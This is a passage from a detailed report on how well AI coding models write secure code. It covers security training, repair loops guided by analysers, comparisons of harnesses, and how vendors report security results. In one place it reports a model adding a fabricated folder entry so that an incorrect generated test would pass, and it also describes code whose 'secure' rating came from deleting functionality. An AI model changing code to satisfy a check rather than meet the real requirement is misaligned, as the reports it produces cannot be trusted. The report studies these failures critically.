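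The paper's headline improvement of about 10% is a relative figure, averaged across CWEval and Meta's CyberSecEval. The joint score rose most on CyberSecEval, by 3 to 5 points, but that benchmark also had the weakest testing, because a language model judged whether the code worked and a static detector judged whether it was secure.

The gap between functionality and security can also shrink because functionality gets worse. For the larger Qwen on CWEval, the difference between the functional score and the joint score fell from 27.3 points to 21.8, and about three-quarters of that drop came from a lower functional score.

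A better reward might help. Le and colleagues, who also rewarded working code, got much higher joint pass rates when they based the security reward on attacking the running program than when they used a trained scoring model like the one in SecCoderX. Sijwali and Saha (2026) also combined functional and security rewards in *SecureCodeRL*, but their scanner found no flaws in a small evaluation, so it's hard to tell from the results whether the security reward works. PurpCode, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2025, used reinforcement learning with rule-based feedback. Wu and colleagues place it among methods that often sacrifice function, although their main comparison doesn't include it.

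### When broken code counts as secure

Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) make the fullest case against these methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*. They tested SafeCoder, its predecessor SVEN, and two methods that leave the model unchanged, CodeGuard+ and PromSec. The 2,341 Python tasks came from two benchmarks, BigCodeBench and an extended version of SecCodePLT. They ran functional tests and three static-analysis tools (CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit) on each program, and counted it as secure only if no tool found a flaw.

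CodeQL was a poor judge of security. It rated nearly all the code secure, including code from models with no security training, while Bandit and Bearer scored most models about 25 points lower. The researchers also checked a sample of programs by hand. Their published breakdown covers 42 programs, of which 21 were vulnerable. CodeQL had found 2 of those, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Using a language model as the judge did not solve the problem, since Llama 3.3 flagged all 42 programs as vulnerable.

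This matters especially for SafeCoder, because CodeQL both selected most of its new training examples and graded its results. A flaw that CodeQL can't detect would be missing from those examples and would go uncounted in the results.

Dai and colleagues found that most of the methods did not raise the joint pass rate and many lowered it. On BigCodeBench, SafeCoder made a statistically significant difference for four of five models, but the joint rate hardly changed for Qwen2.5-Coder. Dai and colleagues mention losses of more than 50% in their abstract, though the clearest examples come from PromSec, which does not train the coding model. Almost nothing improved on the other benchmark, but even GPT-4o solved only 9% of those tasks, which leaves little room for joint rates to differ.

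To find out how the code lost functionality, the researchers examined what each method did to programs that had worked before. An earlier version of the paper, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* by Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), contains the full breakdown. These are the BigCodeBench figures for the two methods that train the model. StarCoder is left out because too little of its code worked for the percentages to mean much.

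| Model | Insecure working code that became secure but stopped working (SVEN, SafeCoder) | Secure working code that stayed secure but stopped working (SVEN, SafeCoder) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19%, 23% | 69%, 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3%, 1% | 34%, 21% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47%, 14% | 59%, 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 8%, 14% | 72%, 84% |

The percentages for DeepSeek-Coder correspond to 146 insecure and 222 secure working programs. SafeCoder turned 20 of the insecure programs into ones that the tools rated secure but that no longer worked. It also broke 63 of the secure programs. A security score counts all 83 broken programs as successes, so the 20 raise the score and the 63 leave it unchanged.

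Of those 20 supposed repairs, 12 were just missing the code that had contained the flaw. Another 5 were still vulnerable in a way the tools had missed. The most extreme example that Dai and colleagues print comes from CodeGuard+. The task was to create a number of files and write a random digit in each, but little more than the imports and the first line of the function remained.

These figures aren't enough to calculate what share of the security gain came from programs that stopped working, because the breakdown omits insecure programs that became secure and kept working. It also omits programs that went from broken to working, so it shows losses of function but not gains. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader figure. In its audit of such methods, 37% to 60% of the outputs rated secure did not work, though some of that code might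 not have worked before the training either.

Testing function and security on separate benchmarks can hide this damage. In tests by Wu and colleagues, SafeCoder's version of CodeLlama solved 35% of the problems in a stricter edition of HumanEval, compared with 26% for the standard CodeLlama. But its functional score fell from 36 to 26 on the security-sensitive requests in CyberSecEval, the tasks on which it was supposed to be more secure.

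Dai and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to SafeCoder and SVEN, and to any security score that doesn't measure whether the code works. It doesn't show that security training must break code. Secure-Instruct raised two models' joint rate, the share of programs that pass both functional and security tests, and SecCoderX at least avoided the large losses of the earlier methods. However, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers in this field use such different datasets and analysers that their reported gains aren't comparable. Even the scores before training differ. CodeLlama-7B scored 8.9% on CWEval in one of the papers above and 19.0% in another, partly because the first used the base model and a strict joint rate, while the second used the instruction-tuned version and gave partial credit.

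### Other weaknesses and larger models

SafeCoder's training mostly did not help models avoid types of weakness missing from the training data. On those types, the security pass rate fell by 4 points for StarCoder-1B, barely moved for CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2, and rose by 10 for Mistral-7B. On types included in the data, it usually rose by 20 to 30 points. The models seem to have learned particular corrections rather than a general way of thinking about attackers.

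Later methods cover more weaknesses but offer little evidence that models learn to avoid weaknesses they weren't trained on. Secure-Instruct's benchmark uses new tasks, but they involve the same 44 types of weakness as its training data. In SecCoderX, the scoring model is given the weakness to look for in each program, and it is less accurate without that information. Both approaches need someone to decide in advance which weaknesses matter, which is hardest when security depends on an unstated policy, as it does when code might expose private information.

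It is also unclear whether results from small models apply to the agents that programmers now use. SafeCoder, Secure-Instruct, ProSec and SecCoderX all come mainly from university groups, and the coding models in their main tests have at most 7 billion parameters, partly because of limited money. Li and colleagues ran everything on five graphics cards, and He and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters in their 7-billion-parameter models because they lacked computing power.

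Large models might respond better to security training. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote nearly twice as many working and secure solutions when the prompt included an extra sentence requesting secure code, which suggests that training could bring out plenty of unused knowledge. ProSec relies on something similar in small models, which could often repair a flaw when told what it was.

But an agent's mistakes may be harder to turn into useful training examples. Fable 5.1 needed about 90 turns of reading to find the right order for two lines in the Vyper compiler. Marking those two lines in a training example would teach a model the answer without the reading that led to it. Reinforcement learning could reward the whole process, but it would take a lot of computation. SecCoderX's training involved up to 1.2 million attempts (24,000 requests, ten attempts at each, five passes through the data). If every attempt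 took 24 minutes, as Fable 5.1's did on that task, that many would take about 55 years of running time. Companies could still do this kind of training, because they can run thousands of attempts at once and would probably choose fewer tasks, but the amount of computation helps explain why a university is unlikely to settle the question.

The leading AI companies could settle the question by publishing functional and joint pass rates for the same large model with and without security training, on weaknesses that the training left out. What they say about training now is usually too general to help. For example, OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with training either with or without security rewards, and Veracode could only guess whether GPT-5 had such training.

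### Why success would count against scale alone

Suppose a company runs this experiment on a small model and a large one. With ordinary training, the gap between functionality and security is 30 points for the small model and 26 for the large one. Security training reduces the gap to 24 points in the small model and 4 in the large one. These numbers are invented, but supporters of scale would probably find this outcome the most encouraging, because the training works far better in the large model.

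It would still be evidence against the claim that scale alone is enough, because size alone narrows the gap by only 4 points. The other 22 points come from changing what the model is trained to do. Size may be necessary for the full benefit, because a small model may lack the knowledge that security training draws on. But for size to be sufficient, the large model would have to close the gap with ordinary training.

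Le and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this, since their larger model did better than the smaller one under each security reward. But without versions trained only on functional rewards to compare against, nobody can tell how much the security reward added at either size.

A programmer waiting for the next release may not care whether its code is safer because the model is larger or because the company added security training. But the company needs to know, because if its managers credit the improvement to size and drop the security training from the next, larger model, they may lose most of the gain.

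## Checking and repairing code with tools

Most companies that use AI-written code can't retrain the model that wrote it, but they can check the code before accepting it. Another proposal is therefore to leave the model unchanged and add software that tests each program and sends any problems back to the model to repair. The model can keep making the same mistakes as long as the software catches them.

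### From first draft to tested repair

The logging function that lets an attacker forge entries is short enough to follow through a whole pipeline:

1. The model writes the function but leaves out the line that removes line breaks.
2. The software runs the functional tests. The function logs "hello" correctly and passes.
3. A static-analysis tool with a rule for log injection reports that a user's message reaches the log unchanged.
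4. The software runs an attack test, which sends a message containing a line break and checks that the log gains only one line. It gains two, so the test fails.
5. The software returns the code to the model with the warning and the failed test.
6. The model adds the missing line.
7. The software runs all the checks again, since the repair may have broken something that worked.

The attack test could look like this:

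```python
def test_forged_entry(tmp_path):
    log = tmp_path / "log.txt"
    log_message(log, "09:14", "hello\n[09:15] Received: refund approved")
    assert len(log.read_text().splitlines()) == 1
```

If a check still fails, the software goes back to step 5, usually up to a fixed number of attempts.

This is an easy example because the analyser has the right rule, somebody thought of the attack, and the repair takes one line. Even so, a repair that removed `\n` but not `\r`, the other character that can start a new line, would pass this test.

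### How the loop goes wrong

A pipeline can't repair a flaw that none of its tools detect. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured how often flaws go undetected by Semgrep and Bandit, two analysers fast enough to run while a model is writing. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks with security tests, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs, so a model that perfectly repaired everything they flagged would still have left more than 94% of those programs insecure.

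The analysers found far more on RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks chosen partly because analysers tend to flag the solutions. They caught 80–94% of the insecure programs, but 39–52% of the working programs they flagged were secure. These figures are rough, because a language model judged the security of each program, and two experts who labelled 50 of them agreed on only 33. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared analysers' verdicts with human-checked labels and also found many errors.

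Programmers tend to ignore false alarms, which at least leaves their code intact. Models often obey them. BaxBench applications must accept connections from other computers, and Semgrep warns about the setting that allows this:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0")     # other computers can connect
app.run(host="127.0.0.1")   # only the same computer can connect
```

The prompt told the models to follow a warning only if it didn't conflict with the task, but in 79 of 83 cases they removed the required setting anyway. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that the attacks broke into fell from 32% to 22%, but many of the attacks failed because nobody could reach the server. The functional pass rate fell from 66% to 48%, and the joint rate fell from 39% to 29%.

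A correct warning can also lead to a broken program if the repair is hard. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a hardened version is a local change, and DeepSeek succeeded in 30 of 99 cases while breaking 2 programs. Removing `eval` from a calculator requires new code to calculate the result. DeepSeek made this kind of repair in 21 of 33 cases without breaking any programs, but Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in only 2 of 63 and broke 23.

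Many repair loops stop as soon as the analyser reports no warnings, which can be too early. In about one in ten cases on RiskyPy, the warning was gone and the program worked, but it was still insecure. Lunghi and colleagues compared four analyser-guided methods on three models. The share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. The share of programs that worked and that a separate judge rated secure rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek.

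One of those two gains came from a method that interrupts the model at the first warning, deletes the flagged line and everything after it, and adds the warning to the prompt. DeepSeek's joint rate on RiskyPy rose from 52.5% to 64.4%, but its functional rate fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. The gap between them shrank by 26 points, and more than half of that came from code that no longer worked. Asking DeepSeek to criticise and revise its own code without an analyser gave almost the same joint rate (63.5%). The analyser's main advantage was that the interruptions used 1.7 times as many tokens as a single attempt, while self-criticism used about 18 times as many.

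Adding more tools can reduce vulnerabilities further. In *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback*, Sriram, Pandita and colleagues (2026) combined compiler messages, CodeQL and KLEE, which explores the different paths a program can take. Vulnerabilities fell by 96% in code from DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Code from CodeLlama-7B was harder to fix, and its rate of critical defects fell from 59% to 22%.

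### Tests written before the code

A pipeline needs an attack test for each task, and most programmers don't write one. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) have a model write it. Their system, SecGent, starts by searching MITRE's catalogue for weaknesses that might affect the task. This search is difficult because a task and the relevant weakness may be described in different words. For example, a request to "store header values" has few words in common with a catalogue entry about line breaks. A direct search put the right weakness among the top five results for only 47% of tasks.

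SecGent therefore has a model generate a hypothetical insecure solution and explain its flaws, then searches with that text as well. It also uses catalogue entries that a model has rewritten in programmers' vocabulary, and has a model rank the results. Together these steps raise the figure to 89%.

A testing model then writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists. The coding model receives the five likely weaknesses but not the tests. If its program fails, the model gets the error messages and proposes a repair. SecGent keeps the repaired version only if it passes a test that the old version failed and still passes every test that the old version passed.

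Al Mamun and Uddin tried this on CWEval, using its tests only for the final scores. The open-weight columns below show averages over four models with 14 to 30 billion parameters.

| Method | Open-weight models, functional | Open-weight models, joint | Claude Sonnet 5.5, functional | Claude Sonnet 5.5, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 73.0% | 51.7% | 84.7% | 81.2% |
| Likely weaknesses from a direct search | 69.5% | 61.9% | 89.6% | 86.6% |
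| CodeGuarder (examples of flawed and repaired code) | 60.1% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| AutoGen (a second agent reviews the code) | 79.1% | 59.1% | 89.9% | 87.9% |
| SecGent | 79.6% | 71.6% | 92.8% | 92.1% |

Retrieved advice made the open-weight models' code more secure but less likely to work. With CodeGuarder, the two effects cancelled out and the joint rate barely changed. Plain descriptions of weaknesses raised the joint rate by 10 points and lowered the functional rate by 3.5 points. In one task, a model given such a description correctly checked a web header for line breaks but also rejected headers listing more than one language, which browsers routinely send.

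SecGent avoided the loss of function, but most of its improvement came from what the model received before it started writing, rather than from the repair loop. Across the five models, the system attempted repairs on 1,292 programs and kept 291 of the repairs. By CWEval's tests, 71 of those 291 turned a failing program into one that was both working and secure, and 11 did the reverse. Of the 71 programs, 66 had not worked before the repair, so the loop was mostly fixing ordinary bugs. Sonnet 5.5's joint rate was 89.4% without repairs and 92.1% with them.

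The 11 failures show how a wrong test can lead to wrong code. One task was to return the output of `ls -l`, a command that lists a folder's contents. The generated test wrongly required the folder's own name to be in the list. The original program was correct and secure, but the model added a made-up entry for the folder, and SecGent kept the change because the test now passed. Four other failures came from the Python log-injection task, where code changed to pass the generated security test failed CWEval's tests.

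### A better standing instruction

Developers can also use an analyser in advance, to improve the wording of the system prompt, the set of instructions that most coding tools give the model with every request. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated this in three stages.

In the first stage, a language model writes ordinary coding requests related to 25 dangerous weaknesses, without mentioning attacks. SecureForge keeps those for which the model under test writes code that Semgrep flags. In the second stage, it rephrases each request again and again to get more variety. It accepts a new version x′ in place of the current one x with this probability:

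```
P(accept) = min(1, p_fail(x′) / p_fail(x))
```

Here p_fail is the estimated chance that a request leads to flagged code. If p_fail is 40% for the current request and 20% for the new one, SecureForge accepts the new one half the time. Accepting some weaker requests lets the search move further from its starting point, while the collection as a whole remains difficult.

In the last stage, an optimiser runs the model on these requests with a candidate system prompt. Another model reads the lines Semgrep flagged and suggests better wording for the prompt, and the process repeats with the best candidates.

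On new requests, the optimised prompts cut the rate of flagged code by up to 48%, while the share of programs that passed their unit tests stayed about the same. Ordinary instructions reduced the rate less. When models were asked for secure production code, 23% of their programs had a flaw that Semgrep could detect, as did more than 13% of the GPT programs that passed their tests. However, one of the two ordinary prompts was a weak comparison because it only asked for "production code" with debugging turned off and never used the word "secure".

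The more serious concern is that Semgrep both guided the optimiser and scored the result. Lunghi and colleagues' experiment shows how far a score from the guiding analyser can exceed one from an independent analyser, so 48% fewer warnings may mean a much smaller drop in real vulnerabilities. The prompts still helped with requests they hadn't been tuned on, raising the share of code that passed both checks by up to 13.5% on 203 Python tasks from real coding sessions. They didn't reduce missing authentication, which Einstein and colleagues suspect depends on design decisions that aren't visible in a single file.

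Einstein and colleagues estimate that optimising the prompt costs about $150 per model, based on 50 million tokens at $15 per million. Those figures give $750, but either sum is small for a company whose programmers would use the prompt every day. The method also works well with a repair loop. A few rounds of scanning and regenerating with an optimised prompt left fewer flagged programs than 30 rounds with ordinary prompts.

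### The same model in two harnesses

An agent's harness already contains such a loop, because it lets the model run tests and edit its code. The Agent Security League includes six comparisons in which only the harness was meant to change. The next table combines the League's stored results for GPT-5.5 with the scores for five Claude models in Compagna's *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor* (2026). "Own harness" means Codex for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code for the Claude models. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

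| Model | Cursor, functional and joint | Own harness, functional and joint | Secure share of working code, Cursor | Secure share, own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 84.9% and 11.2% | 78.2% and 10.6% | 13% | 14% |
| Opus 4.7 | 79.9% and 18.4% | 76.5% and 16.8% | 23% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 75.4% and 20.7% | 73.7% and 14.5% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% and 24.0% | 62.6% and 22.4% | 28% | 36% |
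| Fable 5 | 72.6% and 29.0% | 59.8% and 19.0% | 40% | 32% |
| Sonnet 5 | 63.1% and 15.6% | 83.2% and 19.6% | 25% | 24% |

The harness made a large difference for Fable 5, but not for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. For each of those three models, the joint rates in the two harnesses were within 2 points of each other, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 inside Cursor raised the joint rate by almost 18 points. In the post of 17 June 2026 that reported the Fable 5 result, Compagna argues that the harness can matter more for security than the choice of model, which is too strong as a general rule given these figures. Endor Labs also has an interest in this conclusion because it sells what it calls a "security harness".

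For GPT-5.5, the harness mainly affected whether the code worked. Plate examined 30 tasks that the model failed in Codex but some other combination of model and harness solved. GPT-5.4 had also failed 16 of them in Codex, which suggests that part of the problem lay in the harness.

Fable 5 is the best evidence that a harness can affect security itself. In a task from Wagtail, the website manager, an editor can attach help text to a form. The two versions handled it differently:

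```python
'help_text': field.help_text                                 # Claude Code
options['help_text'] = conditional_escape(field.help_text)   # Cursor
```

The Cursor version escapes the text before it reaches a web page, whereas the Claude Code version lets someone editing the text plant a script in the page. In Cursor, the model searched the project for the escaping function. In Claude Code, it read the same files but did not account for how the text would be displayed.

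Another case looks more like an accident. In a task from LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, the model in Claude Code first wrote a secure draft. The editing tool rejected the draft because the model hadn't yet read the file it was changing. When the model rewrote the code, it left out one of the draft's checks.

Sonnet 5 did worse in Cursor because it often ran out of time. On the first pass, 65 of its 200 tasks timed out there, compared with 20 in Claude Code. Compagna concludes that harness rankings don't last, because each model may suit a different harness. *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark with no link to Endor Labs, supports this. It tested agents on 353 tasks repairing vulnerable code. Several models fully repaired more tasks with the Terminus-2 harness, while average scores for partial repairs were higher with mini-SWE-agent. No combination of model and harness fully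 repaired more than 30% of the tasks.

### Guarantees that cover every input

Tests cover a few attacks, but some methods can rule out a whole type of mistake. These methods only work if somebody defines the mistake first.

Constrained generation blocks the model from writing code that breaks a fixed rule. Livshits favours rules such as a mandatory bounds check before every array access, which would make out-of-bounds reads impossible. Most models write from beginning to end, so when a half-written program hasn't yet cleaned a user's input, the software enforcing the rule can't tell whether a later line will. Livshits therefore prefers diffusion models, which draft the whole program at once and then refine it. A constraint also doesn't ensure that the program is useful. CodeGuard+, which constrains generation, produced the almost empty program that Dai and colleagues printed.

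Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a specification for every possible input, including those no tester thought of. For the logging function, the specification might be that each message adds exactly one line to the file. But if the specification defined only `\n` as a line break, a function that let `\r` through would still satisfy it.

Someone also has to confirm that the specification matches what the user wanted. Livshits describes Astrogator, a system that translates the user's request into a precise but readable query for the user to approve. In a test on 1,260 programs, it verified 83% of the correct ones and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. A developer would have to deal with the rest, and Livshits doubts that people who habitually click "accept all changes" would do so carefully.

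Verified software can also contain unverified parts. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes two compilers that agents wrote with built-in proofs and checks. Random tests and code audits still found defects, and an agent then repaired all of them.

A safe default is the easiest of these methods to adopt. When Python's token library won't run unless the programmer names an algorithm, nearly all code that uses it avoids that flaw, including code written by models that would otherwise overlook it. The library's designers have to decide what is safe, but only once for all their users. The default prevents only that mistake, and a programmer can usually override it.

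Safe framework defaults can make a whole application more secure. In Ong and Vikati's experiment, the application passed 92–96% of 33 attack tests when agents built it with FastAPI, but 73–75% when they built it with Next.js. About half of the difference came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically. The rest came from weaker code that the agents wrote when those protections were missing.

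### The cost of reading every patch

After the automatic checks, a person may still have to read the code. Haynes estimated the cost of this review for Fable 5.1's run in the League, which produced 156 working patches, 67 of them secure. At half an hour per patch and $100 an hour, reviewing all 156 would cost $7,800, compared with $672 for the computation that produced them. The review time and hourly rate are assumptions, and the estimate also assumes that a reviewer would find every flaw in that time. The original programmers and their reviewers had missed these same flaws in the League's tasks.

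Haynes argues that the economics of review get worse as models improve, because cheaper generation means more patches to read at the same price each. This is true of the total bill, but not of the cost of each secure patch. On the same assumptions, that cost is:

```
review cost per secure patch = $50 / secure share of working patches
```

Review cost about $410 per secure patch for Opus 4.5, which had a secure share of 12%, and about $116 for Fable 5.1, which had 43%. A model that writes safer code therefore lowers the review cost of each secure patch. But that cost can't fall below $50 while somebody has to read every patch, even if all of them are secure. Opus 5 had almost the same secure share as Fable 5.1, so its review cost stayed at about $115 per secure patch, although the cost of computation fell from $19 to $10.

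### Whether better models need tools less

Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed little help on CWEval. With only the task description, its gap between functionality and security was 3.5 points, compared with the 13 points that Santos de Moura and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap would have been wider if Sonnet 5.5 had written working but insecure code for just the log-injection and response-splitting tasks, so it seems to have largely avoided the failure that nearly every earlier model shared. The tasks have been public since early 2025, so training on them may explain some of this result. SecGent raised the model's joint rate by 11 points, but 8 of those came from making more of the code work.

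But short functions are the easiest case. In the League's larger projects, Fable 5.1 left the vulnerability in 57% of its working patches. An agent that can run its own code may also miss the flaws. Al Mamun and Uddin ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and told it to check that its code worked. On 48 CWEval tasks, the functional rate was 94.2% and the joint rate 86.7%, and it produced no secure solution to six of the tasks in any of five sessions. With a general request for security, the joint rate rose only to 87.9%, and the functional rate fell to 88.8%. SecGent reached 93.3% on both.

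Better models also seem to make better use of tools. SecGent eliminated 58% of the cases in which Sonnet 5.5 had failed to write code that was both working and secure, but only 26–28% for the two Qwen models. Size doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS are both smaller than the larger Qwen model, yet their failures fell by about the same proportion as Sonnet's. Lunghi and colleagues similarly found that analyser warnings helped DeepSeek but neither of their Qwen2.5 models, even though one had five times as many parameters as the other.

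Better models could also reduce false alarms. The security newsletter tl;dr sec lists several new tools in which a static analyser flags possible flaws and a language model examines each one more closely. This would reduce the false alarms that lead models to break working code, but it would not catch flaws the analyser misses.

Even with better models, a clean result is weak evidence that code is secure. Livshits points out that an automated attacker that finds nothing may not have reached the vulnerable part of the program. Code that passed earlier checks therefore needs checking again with newer tools, even if it hasn't changed.

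## Reporting security beside functional scores

The third proposal is for AI companies to publish security results themselves, so that teams that have to check all their AI-written code at least know which model makes the fewest mistakes. Santos de Moura and colleagues want companies to report the joint pass rate and the functionality-security gap next to the functional scores of every new version, and to compare each new model with its predecessor on every type of weakness before releasing it. Cannavale and colleagues ask for much the same.

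Under a stricter version, the company would hold back a model that had got worse on security, and a software team would refuse to merge a change that made its own code less secure. Neither group of researchers proposes this, but AI companies already block models for other reasons. OpenAI introduced "a blocking alignment evaluation process" that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before staff could use it.

Reporting security beside functional scores might help because companies improve what customers compare. Coding leaderboards such as SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench rank models by functional tests, so writing insecure code that works doesn't lower a model's rank. All the open-weight flagships that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested had ranked among the strongest of their kind on such benchmarks when they were released, and all of them had a gap. If leaderboards ranked models by the joint rate, companies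 would have a commercial reason to close the gap. This is plausible but untested.

### What the 2026 releases report

AI companies publish a good deal about security, but the results they highlight are mostly about hacking. In the summary of its system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the strongest "overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released" and names four tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with results from similar tests, Compagna pointed out that they mostly measure progress in attacking software, not "whether the model writes safe production code".

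OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also begins with hacking. OpenAI says there that Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, and describes new protections against misuse. In the release post, OpenAI calls Astra its best model for software engineering and quotes a customer who says that its code needs less reworking "to reach production quality", which may or may not include security.

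Google's security announcements have a more defensive purpose. Popa and Flynn (2026) introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model tuned to find and confirm vulnerabilities, alongside CodeMender, an agent that finds and fixes them. But a model that finds flaws on request may still introduce them when asked for a new feature.

A programmer can't learn from any of these results how often the model's ordinary code is vulnerable, or whether it is safer than the last version's. Outsiders had to measure that for Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

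Alibaba has come closer to the proposal. VentureBeat reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 61.2% on SecCodeBench, a secure-coding benchmark, compared with 52.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. On CWEval, it had a joint pass rate of 56.32% with one attempt, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. So companies can publish this kind of result. But readers also need the functional rate to calculate the gap between functionality and security, and beating rivals doesn't show that a model improved on its predecessor. That is a concern for Alibaba because Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the earlier Qwen 3 Coder was clearly the least secure of three Qwen flagships on six of 16 weaknesses.

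Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has a published score on CyberSecEval 4, a suite that includes tests for insecure code. LLM Stats' *CyberSecEval 4* ranks it first with 0.630 but lists no other models, so the ranking puts no competitive pressure on developers.

### Why a scanner's score is not enough

The easiest figure to publish would be the share of programs in which a static-analysis tool finds no flaws. A company could raise that figure by making its models write less working code. Dai and colleagues tested PromSec on GPT-3.5. PromSec rewrites a request until a scanner stops finding flaws in the resulting code. The scans showed significantly safer code, but the joint pass rate fell from 32.2% to 24.5%.

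Scanners also miss most flaws. The often-quoted comparison of CodeQL with people reading Copilot's code comes from *SecurityEval Dataset* (Siddiq and Santos, 2022). Siddiq and Santos assembled 130 unfinished Python programs, each open to one of 75 types of weakness. They had Copilot and InCoder, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, complete every program, then ran two scanners on the results and read all the code themselves.

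| Programs with the target weakness, out of 130 | CodeQL | Bandit | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 24 (18.46%) | 14 (10.77%) | 96 (73.84%) |
| InCoder | 20 (15.38%) | 12 (9.23%) | 88 (67.69%) |

CodeQL therefore found at most a quarter of the weaknesses in Copilot's code. That is a poor result, especially as 36 of the 130 programs came from examples in CodeQL's own documentation. However, the scoring was strict, giving no credit for a flaw reported under a related CWE number instead of the right one. Siddiq and Santos also meant the test to demonstrate their dataset. A miss rate of about three-quarters is a fair summary of this test, but it can't be assumed for other scanners and other code.

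It's easy to see how a rule can miss a flaw. Suppose that a website should redirect visitors only to addresses on example.com. Both of these checks are wrong in the same way:

```python
if "example.com" in url:             # matches CodeQL's rule
if url.find("example.com") >= 0:     # does not match it
```

An attacker can get past either check with `https://attacker.net/?example.com`. CodeQL's rule for this mistake looks for only a few ways of writing the check, which include `in` but not `find`.

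A scanner that misses most flaws could still rank models correctly if it missed the same share for each. Siddiq and Santos suggest using scanners for quick comparisons, and in their test both tools agreed with the human readers that InCoder's code was vulnerable slightly less often. But when Dai and colleagues applied PromSec to DeepSeek-Coder, the code became less secure according to Bearer and more secure according to Bandit. A company free to choose its scanner could report the more favorable result. Language models are also unreliable judges when given only the code. One reported that a program leaked private information through its log, but the program didn't write a log.

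### Two sets of tests from one description

A better way to measure security is to run each program and attack it. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) automates this for 307 tasks covering 90 types of weakness. Each task is a plain-language description with no code, function name or fixed list of inputs, so the same task works for Python, C++ and JavaScript.

Patir and colleagues derive two sets of tests from each description. Language models propose the tests, and people check, merge and extend them. A functional test gives an input and the expected output. A security test gives an attack and an outcome that the attack must not achieve. The program may reject the input, clean it or hand it to a safe library, as long as the attack fails. This is fairer than requiring the official repair, as some SusVibes tests do.

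The system then evaluates a model in four steps:

1. The model writes a program from the description.
2. An AI agent works out how to run the program. It may install a missing package or correct its own launch script, but it may not touch the program.
3. The system runs every test and records the output and which lines of the program ran.
4. GPT-5 nano, a small language model, judges each test from the code, the output and that record.

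The record matters because an attack can fail by luck. Here are two functions that read a file from a folder:

```python
def read_unsafe(name):
    try:
        return open("files/" + name).read()
    except OSError:
        return None

def read_safe(name):
    if name != os.path.basename(name):   # refuses any name with a folder in it
        return None
    return read_unsafe(name)
```

If the test input is `../../secret.txt` and no such file exists, both functions return `None`. Only the record shows that the first one tried to open a file outside the folder. A tester could also put a file there and check whether its contents come back, which would need no judge. But the tester would have to do this for each attack, so a judge makes it easier to test hundreds of tasks.

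The table gives the Python results from a 2026 revision of the paper, with one attempt per task. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| System | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Gap (points) | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no harness | 38.6% | 14.8% | 23.8 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no harness | 33.9% | 10.2% | 23.7 | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 46.7% | 24.3% | 22.4 | 52% |
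| GPT-5.4 in OpenHands | 27.3% | 9.5% | 17.8 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 21.7% | 4.9% | 16.8 | 23% |

Ranking these systems by the gap alone would put Claude Code first, although it wrote the least working code and the smallest share of that code was secure. A release should therefore report both pass rates as well as the gap. It should also name the harness, since GPT-5.4's joint rate was more than twice as high in Codex as in OpenHands.

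Patir and colleagues also compared models of different sizes in Python. Functional scores improved with size, but security levelled off well before the largest models. Of ten audited programs that had failed to control their input, nine contained a defence that looked reasonable but didn't stop the attack. The researchers conclude that models recognise the danger but don't cover every case.

That is evidence that scaling alone is not enough, but the low scores should be read with caution. In 14 of the 15 functional failures the researchers inspected, the program returned its answer in the wrong form, such as wrapped in extra formatting. The descriptions don't specify the form, so some of these programs might have been usable.

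The judge also makes mistakes. Compared with human labels on 307 test results, it passed 88.5% of those that people had passed. Patir and colleagues call this error conservative because it can't make code look safer than it is. It can make the gap look wider, though, and a program has to pass all its tests to count. Suppose that a perfect program faces ten tests and that the judge wrongly fails each one 11.5% of the time, independently of the others:

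```
chance of full credit = 0.885^10 ≈ 0.29
```

Real errors probably cluster on a few ambiguous tests, so the loss should be much smaller than this. The rankings are more reliable than the percentages. When the researchers simulated the judge's errors thousands of times, the top model stayed first in at least 98.7% of the runs.

### An average that hides a worse weakness

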